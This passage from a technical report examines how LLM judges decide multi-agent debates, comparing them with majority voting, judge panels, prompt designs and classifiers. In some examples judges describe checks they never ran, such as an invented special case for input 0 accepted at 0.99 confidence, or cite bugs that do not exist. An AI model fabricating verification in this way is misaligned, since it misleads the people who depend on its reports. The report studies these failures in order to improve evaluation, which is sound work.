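Giovannelli and Kent designed the system for questions without an agreed answer, so they report no accuracy figure. In each setting, they ran ten debates between an empiricist and a supernaturalist persona on whether free will exists. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic or weighed both logic and ethics, and the supernaturalist did better when the adjudicator scored only ethics. Hiding the personas didn't make the verdict neutral, because the scoring standard still decided which side did better.

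### Using the reasoning without asking for a verdict

Sakai and colleagues developed a voting method that uses the text of the reasoning without having a model decide which argument is right. They drew 128 solutions to each question from the same small model and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. It keeps more of its vote for that answer when its eight solutions agree more, and passes the rest to other groups, with larger shares going to those whose reasoning is more similar to its own.

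To measure similarity, a second model turns each solution into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A group that receives votes passes on a share in the same way. This continues until all the votes have settled on answers, and the answer with the most votes wins.

A simplified version shows when a minority can win. Suppose *k* groups support the majority's answer and *m* support the minority's, with *n* groups in all. Let *r* be the ratio of the votes a group passes on to the votes it keeps, and let λ be the share of the passed-on votes that goes to the other side. The minority wins if

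*n*(*r*₁λ₁ − *r*₂λ₂) > *k* − *m*

where 1 stands for the majority and 2 for the minority. On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The left side was about 5.4 and the right side was 4, so the minority won. The six groups had reached their answer by similar reasoning, while the ten had arrived at theirs by unrelated routes.

The method answered 42.2% of 12,032 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 40.7% for majority voting. It corrected 366 wrong majorities and overturned 185 right ones. Sakai and colleagues credit the gain to the consistency weights, but they also report that it disappeared when the similarity scores were made almost uniform, so the method seems to need both the weights and the similarity scores.

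It needs no answer key, training or judge prompt. But it measures only whether solutions are similar, and a shared misconception also produces similar solutions. In the price problem, the agents that answer 200 would probably give similar explanations of why the changes cancel, which would help them keep their majority. A judge can at least check whether the changes do cancel.

### Is checking easier than solving?

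A common reason for using a judge is that checking an argument is easier than finding the answer. This is clearest when one fact settles the matter, as the 240 does in the price problem. Likewise, a single input that makes a program fail proves the program wrong, even to a judge that couldn't have written a correct one.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of a set of logic puzzles by itself, but it judged proposed solutions more accurately when a critic joined the debate. Critics helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as they did without a critic. The critics gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which a program failed.

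In the other two pairs, critics made no difference. They were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Once a critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking of its own and treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. The difference between a critic's ability to solve problems and its ability to check solutions did not predict which pairs would benefit. Five pairs are far too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that having solutions that are easy to check helps little if the judge does not check them.

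Refuting an argument is also easier than confirming it, because the judge needs to find only one bad step rather than verify every step. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. It would accept a flawless ten-step solution 81.7% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but a flawless fifty-step solution only 36.4% of the time. A more lenient judge would make fewer false objections but miss more real mistakes. If an opponent points to one doubtful step, the judge can check that step instead of all fifty. The judge loses this advantage if the flaw is spread over many plausible steps or the opponent can't locate it.

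A judge can't recover a missing fact by reading the debate carefully. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters argue about a text that the judge can't see, so if they disagree about what it contains, the judge can't check directly. Some systems mark quotations that a program has verified, but a debater can still use a genuine quotation unfairly.

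In Wu and Cardie's results on MuSiQue, the debate system of Liang and colleagues, which can't look anything up, gave the exact answer 7.6% of the time. A single agent that could search, with no judge, scored 30.4%, and *Reasoning Court* scored 36.0%. Most of the difference between the debate system and *Reasoning Court* therefore came from finding the evidence rather than judging it.

Judge models can make mistakes even when they are given the right answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of other models' solutions and gave them the reference answer each time. The best judge was right in 89.55% of its verdicts. The leading judges scored 92–97% on mathematics, where they often needed only to match a number, but 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

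Letting the judge reason before answering didn't always help. Of the 13 judges tested with and without this reasoning, 8 did better on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, while 8 did better on general reasoning when they could think first. Thinking first raised one model's score from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

### Whether several judges beat one

A panel of judges needs a rule for combining its verdicts, which is the same problem that a judge was meant to solve. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel in which three copies of one model play a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and a program combines their verdicts by fixed rules. The skeptic has a veto, but the program applies the majority's verdict first, so the skeptic can't block a claim that the other two judges accept.

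Laddha and colleagues tried all ten three-judge panels from their five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61% by majority vote, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. That difference is about 39 of 64,824 verdicts, well within the margin of error. If the three judges had made independent mistakes, with the same chance of error on every question, the panel would have scored 96.8%. It achieved almost none of that potential gain because the judges tended to be wrong about the same solutions.

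Laddha and colleagues found that panels of judges that debated did worse than their best member alone. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another and revised for up to five rounds, and a majority vote decided the verdict if they still disagreed. The best panels made up of copies of one model scored 0.69 or 0.77 points lower than that member, depending on the model, and the best panel of different models scored 3.29 points lower. The researchers suggest that a confident but wrong judge can talk the others out of a correct verdict.

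Hu and colleagues, whose theorem on debate and voting appeared earlier, reached the opposite conclusion in their experiments. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Laddha and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Given to the judges | Not given |
| Task | Mark a solution correct or incorrect | Compare responses or answer questions |
| Debating panel | Three different models or three copies of one | Seven copies of one model |
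| Maximum rounds of debate | 5 | 10 |
| Baseline for debate | Strongest member alone | Majority vote |

Hu and colleagues' results are also more mixed than their conclusion suggests. Debate scored higher than voting in 15 of 22 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. The differences ranged from a gain of 4.1 points to a loss of 7.8, and the average was a gain of 0.3. Most were no larger than the standard errors. The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored higher with debate than with voting on all six tests, so debate may help more capable judges, but one model is not enough to establish that.

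The different baselines don't explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues also report scores for a single copy of each model, and debate beat those in 17 of the 22 comparisons. In the other study, debates among copies of one model lost to a single copy. A more likely reason is whether the judges have a reference answer. A judge that has one can often settle the case alone, so other judges have little to add and some chance of misleading it. Without one, a judge may notice something that the others missed. Neither study varied this factor alone, so the explanation is untested.

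The judges in Hu and colleagues' debates lost much of their independence. On JudgeBench, a test of choosing between difficult pairs of responses, the number of correct judges out of seven varied widely at the start, but after two rounds it had moved towards either zero or seven. A unanimous panel at that point gives the user little more information than a single judge would, and it has cost at least seven times as much to run.

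## What the judge's system prompt must do

A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions a model receives before it sees the case. A prompt as short as Liang and colleagues' leaves the model to decide how to check an answer, what to ignore, and what to do if every answer looks wrong.

The table shows a seven-instruction prompt written for this report as an illustration. No experiment has tested it. The right-hand column contains annotations that the judge would not see.

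| Prompt | Mistake it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide which final answer to the question is correct. Do not decide who argued better. | Rewarding good writing |
| 2. Treat every statement in the transcript as a claim to check, including claims that someone has already checked it. | Summarising opinions |
| 3. Find the first step on which the solutions differ. Test it against the question itself, by a calculation, a counterexample or a quotation from the source. Then check that the rest of the favoured solution follows. | Checking only the easy parts |
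| 4. Give no weight to length, confident wording or who wrote a solution. | Following irrelevant cues |
| 5. If no answer survives the check, return "none". If you cannot carry out the check, return "undecided". | Forced guesses |
| 6. Write the check first, then the verdict. Do not describe a check that you have not carried out. | Excuses for a snap verdict |
| 7. End with the answer, the step that decided it, and the probability from 0 to 100 that the answer is correct. | Verdicts that nobody can review |

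### The prompt applied to the price problem

In the price problem, the solutions first differ on which amount the second percentage applies to. The price rises before it falls, so the cut is 20% of 240, and the rest of the third solution follows from that. The judge returns 192, identifies the choice of that amount as the deciding step, and might put the probability at 99. The check would give the same result if two agents had answered 192 and only one had answered 200.

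Suppose instead that the third agent chose the right amount but miscalculated 20% of 240 as 46, and so answered 194. A judge that stopped at the first difference would accept 194. The last sentence of instruction 3 requires the judge to keep checking, which takes it to the faulty multiplication. It should then return "none", since 200 and 194 are both wrong. The program that called the judge can ask the agents to try again.

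The prompt would help little if all three agents had subtracted 40 twice. Their solutions would not differ, so the judge would find nothing when following instruction 3.

### Asking for the correct answer

Judge prompts often ask for more than correctness. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. That suits the paper's task of choosing the better of two chatbot responses. In the price problem, a judge given this prompt could let a clear and detailed account of why the changes cancel make up for a wrong answer, because accuracy is only one of the six qualities.

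*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a narrower judge prompt for programming problems. The only question is whether the program gives correct output, and the debate rules bar arguments about speed or memory. The judge rules separately on the proposer's solution and the critic's opinion of it, and the prompt states that both can be wrong, so the judge never has to name a winner.

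A prompt can also ask the judge to score each answer instead of choosing between them, but the two methods often disagree. Feng and colleagues had 13 models do both. On closely matched responses, even the most consistent model's scores agreed with its choices only 41.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that models lack a well-calibrated scale for rating a response on its own.

### What counts as a check

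Instructing a judge to check does not ensure that it will. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the original prompt required a worked trace, a step-by-step run through the program on an example input. Another model, Claude Opus, reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts. After a debate, Qwen3.5-35B had done its own checking in 98% of the sampled verdicts and gpt-oss-20B in 31%. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure rose to 82% after *consultancy*, the comparison condition in which one model argues for its answer unopposed. No person verified these ratings, but the differences are too large for small rating errors to explain.

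Judges sometimes report checks that they never carried out. For input 0, one program should have printed 1 but would have printed 4. The critic pointed to that input, though it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. Instruction 6 forbids inventing checks, but a model that does so may be unable to detect it.

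Judges may also do real checks on the wrong part of the solution. One programming task required a tree, a set of points branching out from a single root, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the proposer's program accepted requests for 3 or 4. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples printed in the problem and one trivial case, found no fault and accepted the program. After the critic explained the minimum, the judge made up its own impossible request, traced how the program would handle it and rejected the program.

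Instruction 3 requires a test against the question itself because judges tend to work within the assumptions of the solution they are reading. On grid puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples and applying it, the reviewer found that in 89–100% of the wrong solutions that judges accepted, the judge had adopted the proposer's rule and confirmed that the answer followed from it, without testing the rule. The paper proposes, but does not test, having the judge compare the two sides' assumptions and name the strongest check that would distinguish them.

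A judge that starts at the first disagreement has less to check, but it will miss any earlier mistake that all the agents made. If the solutions agree on ten steps and differ on the eleventh, for example, the judge never checks the first ten. Where correlated errors are likely, it needs to check the shared steps too.

### Signals the judge should ignore

In their prompt, Feng and colleagues told the judge to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 models, still gave inconsistent verdicts when the order changed, on 25.0% of closely matched pairs and 7.2% of pairs that clearly differed in quality. Some of these changes may be random. The researchers did not run the experiment without the instruction, so it may have helped, but it did not make the verdicts fully consistent.

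The prompt should tell the judge to ignore how confident an agent sounds and which model it is. A judge that can test the disputed step needs neither signal. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, agents did better when they gave more weight to confident answers, but those agents had been trained to rate their confidence, which is different from writing in a confident tone. A model with a better record does deserve more trust, so if the judge cannot test the step, a program can weight the answers by each model's measured record. This is safer than letting the judge decide how much to trust a well-known model.

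### Leaving room for doubt

The prompt should let the judge reject every candidate. One prompt that Feng and colleagues reproduce, from a benchmark with four candidate responses, requires the judge to choose one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* instead recommends letting the judge conclude that neither side has supported its position.

The prompt must also state how much evidence a verdict requires. The programming judge had to find a concrete input that fails before rejecting a program, and verify at least one non-trivial example before accepting one. When in doubt, it was told to lean towards acceptance. Such a rule determines the verdict in many hard cases. When the agents are split, a natural default is to keep the majority's answer unless the judge finds a specific mistake. The "undecided" option makes this possible, because the program can return the majority vote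 whenever the judge could not carry out a check. A judge might overuse this option, so developers should count how often it appears.

Instruction 6 puts the check before the verdict because a language model writes its text in order, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot change it. Feng and colleagues compared judges that explained themselves before the verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. On the clearly different pairs, 10 of the 13 models were less consistent without the explanation. On the closely matched pairs, 7 were less consistent and 6 were more consistent. Qwen3-30B's mismatches rose from 41.3% to 64.9% without the explanation, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7% to 34.9%. Similarly, thinking first improved accuracy for some of Laddha and colleagues' small judges but not for others. Writing the check first is a sensible default, and it gives a person something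 to inspect, but developers should test it on their own model.

The probability in instruction 7 is useful only after it has been checked against known results. On a set of questions with an answer key, about 90% of the verdicts that a judge rates at 90% should be right. The 0.99 attached to the invented special rule shows that the number is unreliable on its own. How often the judge returns the same verdict over several runs may be a better guide, as agreement between samples was for Sakai and colleagues' small model.

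### Should the judge solve the problem first?

In Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated system for ranking chatbots, the judge is prompted to write its own answer before evaluating the chatbots' answers. Feng and colleagues describe this as a way to get a high-quality assessment, but do not compare this judge with one that skips the step.

The benefit depends on how good the judge is at the task. Gemini 3 Flash could seldom solve the logic puzzles by itself, so it might have rejected correct solutions because they differed from its own. A judge about as capable as the agents has more to gain, especially if the agents tend to persuade one another. In that case, the program should request the judge's solution in a separate call before showing it the transcript. The judge can then treat its own solution as one more claim to check.

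### Should the judge see the vote count?

A short calculation shows how much evidence the vote count provides. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If one answer leads by *d* votes, the odds that it is right are

(*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵈ to 1

With *p* = 0.7, a two-to-one majority is right 70% of the time, as often as a single agent, because the dissenter cancels one of the two votes and leaves a lead of one. A four-to-one majority has a lead of three votes and is right 92.7% of the time.

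Now suppose a judge that has not seen the vote count picks the right answer 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the agents' mistakes. If it sides with the minority in a two-to-one split, its odds of 4 to 1 outweigh the majority's 7 to 3. The minority is then right about 63% of the time, so its answer should replace the majority's. If the judge sides with a lone dissenter against four agents, the dissenter is right only about 24% of the time, so the majority's answer should stand.

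A program can do this calculation if it has the vote count and the judge does not. If the judge has already used the vote count, the program would count the same votes twice. Correlated errors make a lead weaker evidence than the formula implies, so developers would need to estimate its strength from past questions.

Telling the judge to disregard how many agents gave each answer is a weaker safeguard than hiding the count. One judge given this instruction still did worse than a majority vote. To hide the count, the program has to group the agents by final answer and show the judge one solution per group, which can leave out the best argument for an answer. If two agents reached 192 and only one explained why the cut applies to 240, choosing between their solutions at random would drop that explanation half the time.

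### Criteria written in advance

A developer can also have the judge write its criteria, or *rubric*, before it judges anything. Feng and colleagues tested whether this makes verdicts more consistent. They collected 650 questions with six responses each and had the judge compare all 15 pairs of responses to each question in both orders. They measured the share of pairs on which the two orders gave different verdicts. They also measured contradictions in the ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change to remove them.

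In the rubric condition, the judge wrote one set of criteria per question and used it for every pair of responses. On closely matched responses, this reduced mismatches between the two orders by 16.1% and ranking contradictions by 11.0%. These reductions are relative, so a judge whose verdicts had differed between orders on 40 pairs out of 100 would still have mismatches on about 34. The researchers conclude that, without a rubric, models change their criteria to suit each pair.

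More consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. Across the 13 models, those with fewer ranking contradictions also tended to make fewer errors on questions with known preferences (a rank correlation of 0.879), but this compares different models and does not show that a rubric makes a given model more accurate. On the price problem, a judge would be consistent whether it wrote "each percentage applies to the price at that moment" or "equal percentages cancel", but its verdicts would be right only with the first rule.

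### Why a longer list of rules can weaken each rule

Adding criteria also has a drawback. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether judges apply a rule the same way when it is given alone and when it is one of many. Six judge models read 500 conversations between users and AI systems. The 57 rules came from a simplified version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The researchers ran every judgment five times.

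In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI model replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the whole list of rules differs from the one implied by its separate verdicts on each rule. Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the list. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations when given two rules and on 40–80% when given all 57.

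Part of this increase could come simply from checking more rules. If each check independently had a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, at least one false alarm would occur in 4.0% of conversations with two rules and 68.4% with 57. But the study also compared verdicts on the same rule in the two settings, where false alarms adding up across rules can't explain a difference. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted by a statistically significant amount on 64.9–78.9% of the rules, almost always becoming more lenient with the full list.

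Requiring the judge to give a verdict on each rule did not reliably reduce inconsistency. The researchers compared a plain prompt with one that encouraged these verdicts and one that required them through a fixed output format. The required format reduced inconsistency for Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. The judges' overall verdicts almost always agreed with the individual verdicts in the same response, so the models were combining them correctly. However, their reading of each rule changed when the other rules were present.

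Two other remedies did better. Training the judge Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% on new conversations. Rewriting the rules to remove ambiguity made 17.8% of conversations consistent with one version and 21.4% with the other, and made only 4.0% inconsistent. Both versions stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

The study has no answer key, so the stricter verdict is not always the right one. A judge that sees only a rule about regulated advice may be too quick to find a violation. However, Liao and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which separate calls were better than a single call at checking whether responses met a rubric.

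Rules about a chatbot's behaviour also differ from instructions for judging a debate, so the result may not fully carry over. The result is still a reason to keep the judge's prompt short and to say which instruction takes priority if two conflict. A criterion that allows no exceptions, such as a ban on invented quotations, should get its own model call.

### How the prompt changed debate's measured advantage

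The wording of a judge's prompt can also change an experiment's outcome. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage over consultancy on one set of programming problems was 14.0 points with the original prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one. The proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3.5-122B, and the judge was the smaller Qwen3.5-35B.

The researchers deleted four clauses from the judge's prompt. These told the judge to

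- trace the program through an example in full;
- treat the proposer's defence of its own program as biased;
- reject a program only on the basis of a concrete failing input;
- lean towards acceptance when in doubt.

The researchers reran only the final judging call on about 975 problems, using the existing solutions and speeches. They also tried both prompts with a judge as large as the debaters.

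The scores below are macro-F1, out of 100. This measure gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. Rounding makes some gains slightly different from what you get by subtracting the scores shown.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
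| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The gap narrowed because the smaller judge did much better in consultancy without the four clauses, while debate results hardly changed. About half of debate's original advantage therefore came from a prompt that hurt the judge's performance in consultancy. The paper treats 7.3 points as an estimate robust to the prompt, but two prompts are too few to establish that, and a third might narrow the gap further or widen it.

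The researchers had expected a different result. They wrote the simpler prompt after finding debates in which both sides correctly said a program worked, but the judge overruled them by citing a bug that didn't exist. In one, the judge claimed that a line would corrupt the end of a list, although the line above it prevented that. Telling the judge to construct an independent counterexample seems to have encouraged it to make one up.

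The researchers suggest that the clauses led the smaller judge to overrule correct solutions in consultancy too, but the published error rates do not support this as a full explanation. Under the original prompt, the judge rejected a right solution in only 3.5% of consultancy cases and accepted a wrong one in 16.0%. Removing every wrong rejection would have raised its score to only about 73, so the simpler prompt must also have made it accept fewer wrong solutions. The third and fourth clauses may be responsible, since both favour acceptance. The researchers removed all four clauses together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

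The simpler prompt had the opposite effect on another judge, gpt-oss-20B, lowering its debate score from 78.7 to 73.2 when it judged solutions by gpt-oss-120B. Formatting errors caused some of the drop, as the share of debate verdicts that the program could read fell from over 99% to 87%. The deleted clauses had apparently helped this model follow the required format. A prompt tuned on one judge therefore needs retesting before it is used with another.

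### What to leave to code

A program can enforce several of the judge's duties without relying on the judge to follow instructions. It can replace the agents' names with random letters so that the judge cannot favour a name. It can also delete introductions in which an agent identifies itself, though it cannot easily hide a familiar writing style.

The program can check whether order affects the verdict by running the judge twice with the candidates swapped, as Arena-Hard-Auto does. If both runs return the same answer, the program accepts it. If they differ, the program can treat the case as undecided and use the majority vote. With a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro, this would happen for about a quarter of closely matched pairs. Three candidates have six possible orders, but three runs are enough to put each candidate in each position once. Changing the order doesn't protect against a mistake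 that the judge makes in every order.

Any check that can run as a program should run as one. Running the disputed code would have exposed both the invented bug and the invented special rule. A calculator can multiply 240 by 0.2, and a program can search a source for an exact quotation. That leaves the judge to decide which test matters and what the result means for the answer.

The program should also check that the verdict is one of the permitted options and ask again if it is not. If it silently counts unreadable verdicts as wrong, a change in the judge's formatting will look like a change in its judgment.

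## Measured comparisons of judges with majority votes

A judge limited to choosing among the agents' answers can beat a majority vote only when the agents disagree and it overrules the majority. Its net gain over the vote is the number of wrong majority answers it corrects minus the number of correct ones it overrules.

### The break-even condition

Let *m* be the share of split cases in which the minority is right, and suppose for now that the majority is right in the rest. The judge flips a fraction *r* of the cases in which it should and a fraction *f* of the cases in which it should not. It beats the vote only if *mr* is larger than (1 − *m*)*f*, which means

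*f* / *r* < *m* / (1 − *m*)

Compared with majority voting, a judge changes accuracy on split questions by *mr* − (1 − *m*)*f*, where *m* is the share of splits in which the minority is right, *r* is the rate at which the judge flips a wrong majority, and *f* is the rate at which it flips a right one. If the minority is right in a quarter of the splits, the judge must be more than three times as likely to flip a wrong majority as a right one to improve accuracy. If the minority is right in half of them, the judge only has to be more likely to flip a wrong majority than a right one. Multiplying the change by the share of all questions that are split gives the change in overall accuracy.

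The condition also means that the judge must be right in more of the split cases than the majority is. Wu and Cardie's judge chose correctly in 84% of the fact-checking cases in which one agent was right and the other was wrong. If it were as accurate when two agents disagreed with a third, it would beat a majority that is right in 75% of splits and lose to one that is right in 90%.

When both sides of a split are wrong, switching from one answer to the other doesn't affect accuracy, so the limit excludes these cases. It is the number of splits in which the minority is right divided by the number in which the majority is right.

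### A judge that lost to the vote

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) counted how often a judge flipped the majority's answer. Three agents debated 1,754 questions from six public tests. GPT-4o-mini played a rigorous auditor, Gemini 2.0 Flash a balanced analyst and Claude Haiku 4.5 an intuitive challenger. Each agent first answered alone, then had two rounds to revise, and was prompted to change its answer only for a concrete logical reason.

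After the debate, the three agents still split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%). The lone agent was right on 175 of these (25.5%). Majority voting was 74.3% accurate, and a judge that overruled the majority on exactly those 175 questions would have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

The actual judge, GPT-4o, read the full transcripts. Its instructions were to go by the quality of the reasoning instead of the vote count, and to output only the answer. It made 70 correct flips and 94 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. With *r* = 70/175 = 0.40 and *f* = 94/511 = 0.18, *f*/*r* is 0.46, above the limit of 175/511 = 0.34.

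The loss could be partly due to chance. If each flip were equally likely to be correct or wrong, a gap of 24 or more among 164 flips would occur about 7% of the time.

Oddly, the published totals treat the majority as right in all 511 of the other splits, with no case in which both sides were wrong, although most of the questions have several options or ask for a number. The totals also imply that the vote was right on about 74% of the unanimous questions, no more often than on the splits, though agreement among three models from different companies should make a correct answer more likely. If all three agents were wrong in some of the 511 splits, some of the judge's "wrong" flips only replaced one wrong answer with another, and its true loss was smaller. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears on WinoGrande, where each question has only two options.

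The limit varied greatly between the six tests. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Split cases | Minority right | Limit for *f*/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 115 | 54 (47.0%) | 0.89 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 33 | 14 (42.4%) | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 76 | 21 (27.6%) | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 76 | 16 (21.1%) | 0.27 |
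| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 236 | 49 (20.8%) | 0.26 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 150 | 21 (14.0%) | 0.16 |

A judge with a ratio of 0.46 on every test would gain on the first two and lose on the other four. The paper gives GPT-4o's flips only in total, so its ratio may also have varied between tests. Still, to predict whether a judge will help, a developer needs to know how often the minority is right on that kind of question, and can't learn this from the judge's score on another benchmark.

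### Why a convincing argument may not be enough

Bayes' rule gives the same result from the point of view of someone who has just read a good minority argument. It multiplies the odds that the minority is right by a factor that measures the new evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(judge convinced | minority right) / P(judge convinced | minority wrong)

The minority was right in 175 cases and wrong in 511, so the odds in its favour before anyone reads the arguments are about 1 to 2.9. GPT-4o sided with the minority in 40% of the cases where the minority was right and 18% of those where it was wrong, so its support multiplies the odds by about 2.2, to roughly 3 to 4. When GPT-4o sides with the minority, the minority is therefore right 42.7% of the time (70 of 164 flips).

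A minority that convinced GPT-4o was right far more often than the average minority, so the judge's opinion was evidence. But the majority was still more likely to be right in the cases where the judge overruled it. Overruling the majority would have been justified only if the minority's argument was at least 2.9 times as likely to convince the judge when it was right as when it was wrong.

Evidence easily meets this threshold if a wrong minority can seldom produce it. Suppose the dissenter points to a miscalculation in the majority's solution and a calculator confirms it. If this happens in 50% of the cases in which the minority is right and 2% of those in which it is wrong, the odds that the minority is right rise by a factor of 25, to about 8.6 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. In the price problem, the objection that the cut applies to 240 is this kind of evidence. A fluent explanation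 is not, because an agent can write one for either answer.

### A classifier that flips rarely

He and colleagues also built a program to decide when to flip. It uses LightGBM, a standard machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The program describes every debate with 22 numbers:

- Ten cover the agents' behaviour, such as whether the minority held its position throughout and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
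- Four cover the votes, such as the number of different answers at the start.
- Eight come from GPT-4o's assessment of the reasoning, including a score from 1 to 5 for each side and whether the minority found a logical error in the majority's case.

The trees use these numbers to estimate the probability that the minority is right, and the program flips if the estimate exceeds a threshold. It made 39 correct flips and 9 wrong ones, a gain of 1.71 points. It made barely half as many correct flips as the judge did, but only about a tenth as many wrong ones. Its ratio *f*/*r* was 0.08.

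The gain is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each test's threshold by checking which one gave the best result on that test's predictions, although the classifier never trained on the questions it was predicting. The best single threshold for all six tests gave a gain of 1.08 points, and any threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 gave some gain.

The samples are also small. The gain on WinoGrande is one question, and ARC-Challenge had only 33 split cases. The procedure gave a gain of between 1.31 and 2.00 points with each of 20 random seeds, but every run used the same questions. The method also needs split cases with known answers for training, which a developer may not have.

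The classifier did best on GSM8K, where all 11 of its flips were correct. The researchers explain that the signs of a correct minority are very clear there because the minority often introduces new steps or points out arithmetic errors. On MMLU-STEM, which depends more on knowledge, the classifier made 16 correct flips and 7 wrong ones, out of 9 wrong flips overall. In most of the wrong flips, the dissenter had behaved much like a correct minority, for example by holding its position and offering arguments that seemed independent.

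### Why GPT-4o did worse than the classifier

He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to blind spots that it shares with the agents. They conclude that another language model can't solve the problem of correlated errors, but that a program working from behaviour can. Shared blind spots would explain why the judge failed to support 105 correct minorities, but the majority vote gets those cases wrong too. The judge did worse than the vote because it overturned 94 correct majorities, and shared blind spots would explain those errors only if the judge shared them with the lone dissenter.

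This may have happened sometimes, since OpenAI makes both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini dissented in six of the classifier's nine wrong flips. The paper does not report which model dissented in the judge's wrong flips.

It seems more likely that the judge flipped too easily because it was given no threshold for how strong the evidence had to be. The researchers also tried flipping whenever GPT-4o scored the minority's reasoning above the majority's by a large enough margin. This made 7 correct flips and 3 wrong ones. The gain is tiny, but it comes from the same model's assessment of the same arguments. When the classifier used only the eight numbers from GPT-4o's assessment, without the other 14, it made 17 correct flips and 7 wrong ones.

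The behavioural numbers are still the more useful part. Without GPT-4o's assessment, the classifier made 32 correct flips and 7 wrong ones. The missing experiment that would settle the question would have the judge state a probability and flip only when it exceeds a threshold chosen on past cases, as the classifier does.

GPT-4o also had to answer without writing out a check. This tested the model's immediate impression of a debate, which is quite different from what the judge prompt in the previous section requires.

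### Reading only the steps in dispute

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, keep a language model as the judge but change what it reads. Their system, AgentAuditor, combines the agents' solutions into a *reasoning tree*:

1. A program cuts each solution into steps and turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
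2. It adds the solutions to the tree one at a time. If a step is similar enough to one already at that point, the program merges the two. Otherwise it starts a new branch.
3. Where the tree branches, the judge reads the shared steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch. It then chooses a branch.
4. The system follows that branch to the next split, until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open, compare their answers at the end and fall back on the best-supported answer if it can't decide.

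Suppose all three solutions to the price problem begin by working out that the price rises to 240. The tree shows this shared step once, then splits at the fall into one branch that subtracts 40 and another that subtracts 48. The two agents that made the same mistake share a branch, so the judge reads their argument only once. The judge is also told how many agents support each branch, and is instructed to choose by the quality of the reasoning, not by popularity.

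In one of the paper's examples, six friends each eat 6 slices of cheese pizza and 4 of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the friends need 36/12 + 24/8 = 6 pizzas. One agent added the 6 and the 4, so it could no longer divide each kind by the right number of slices. Another counted the host, Kate, as a seventh eater. The judge found both mistakes at the steps where the solutions diverged and chose the remaining branch.

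The researchers also train the judge, because they expect an untrained one to favour the branch with more supporters even when its evidence is weaker. They collect cases with known answers in which one branch leads to the right answer and another to a wrong one. Let *w* be choosing the right branch and *l* choosing the wrong one, π the probability that the model in training gives to a choice, and π₀ the probability it gave before training. The training minimises

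−log σ(β log[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − β log[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)])

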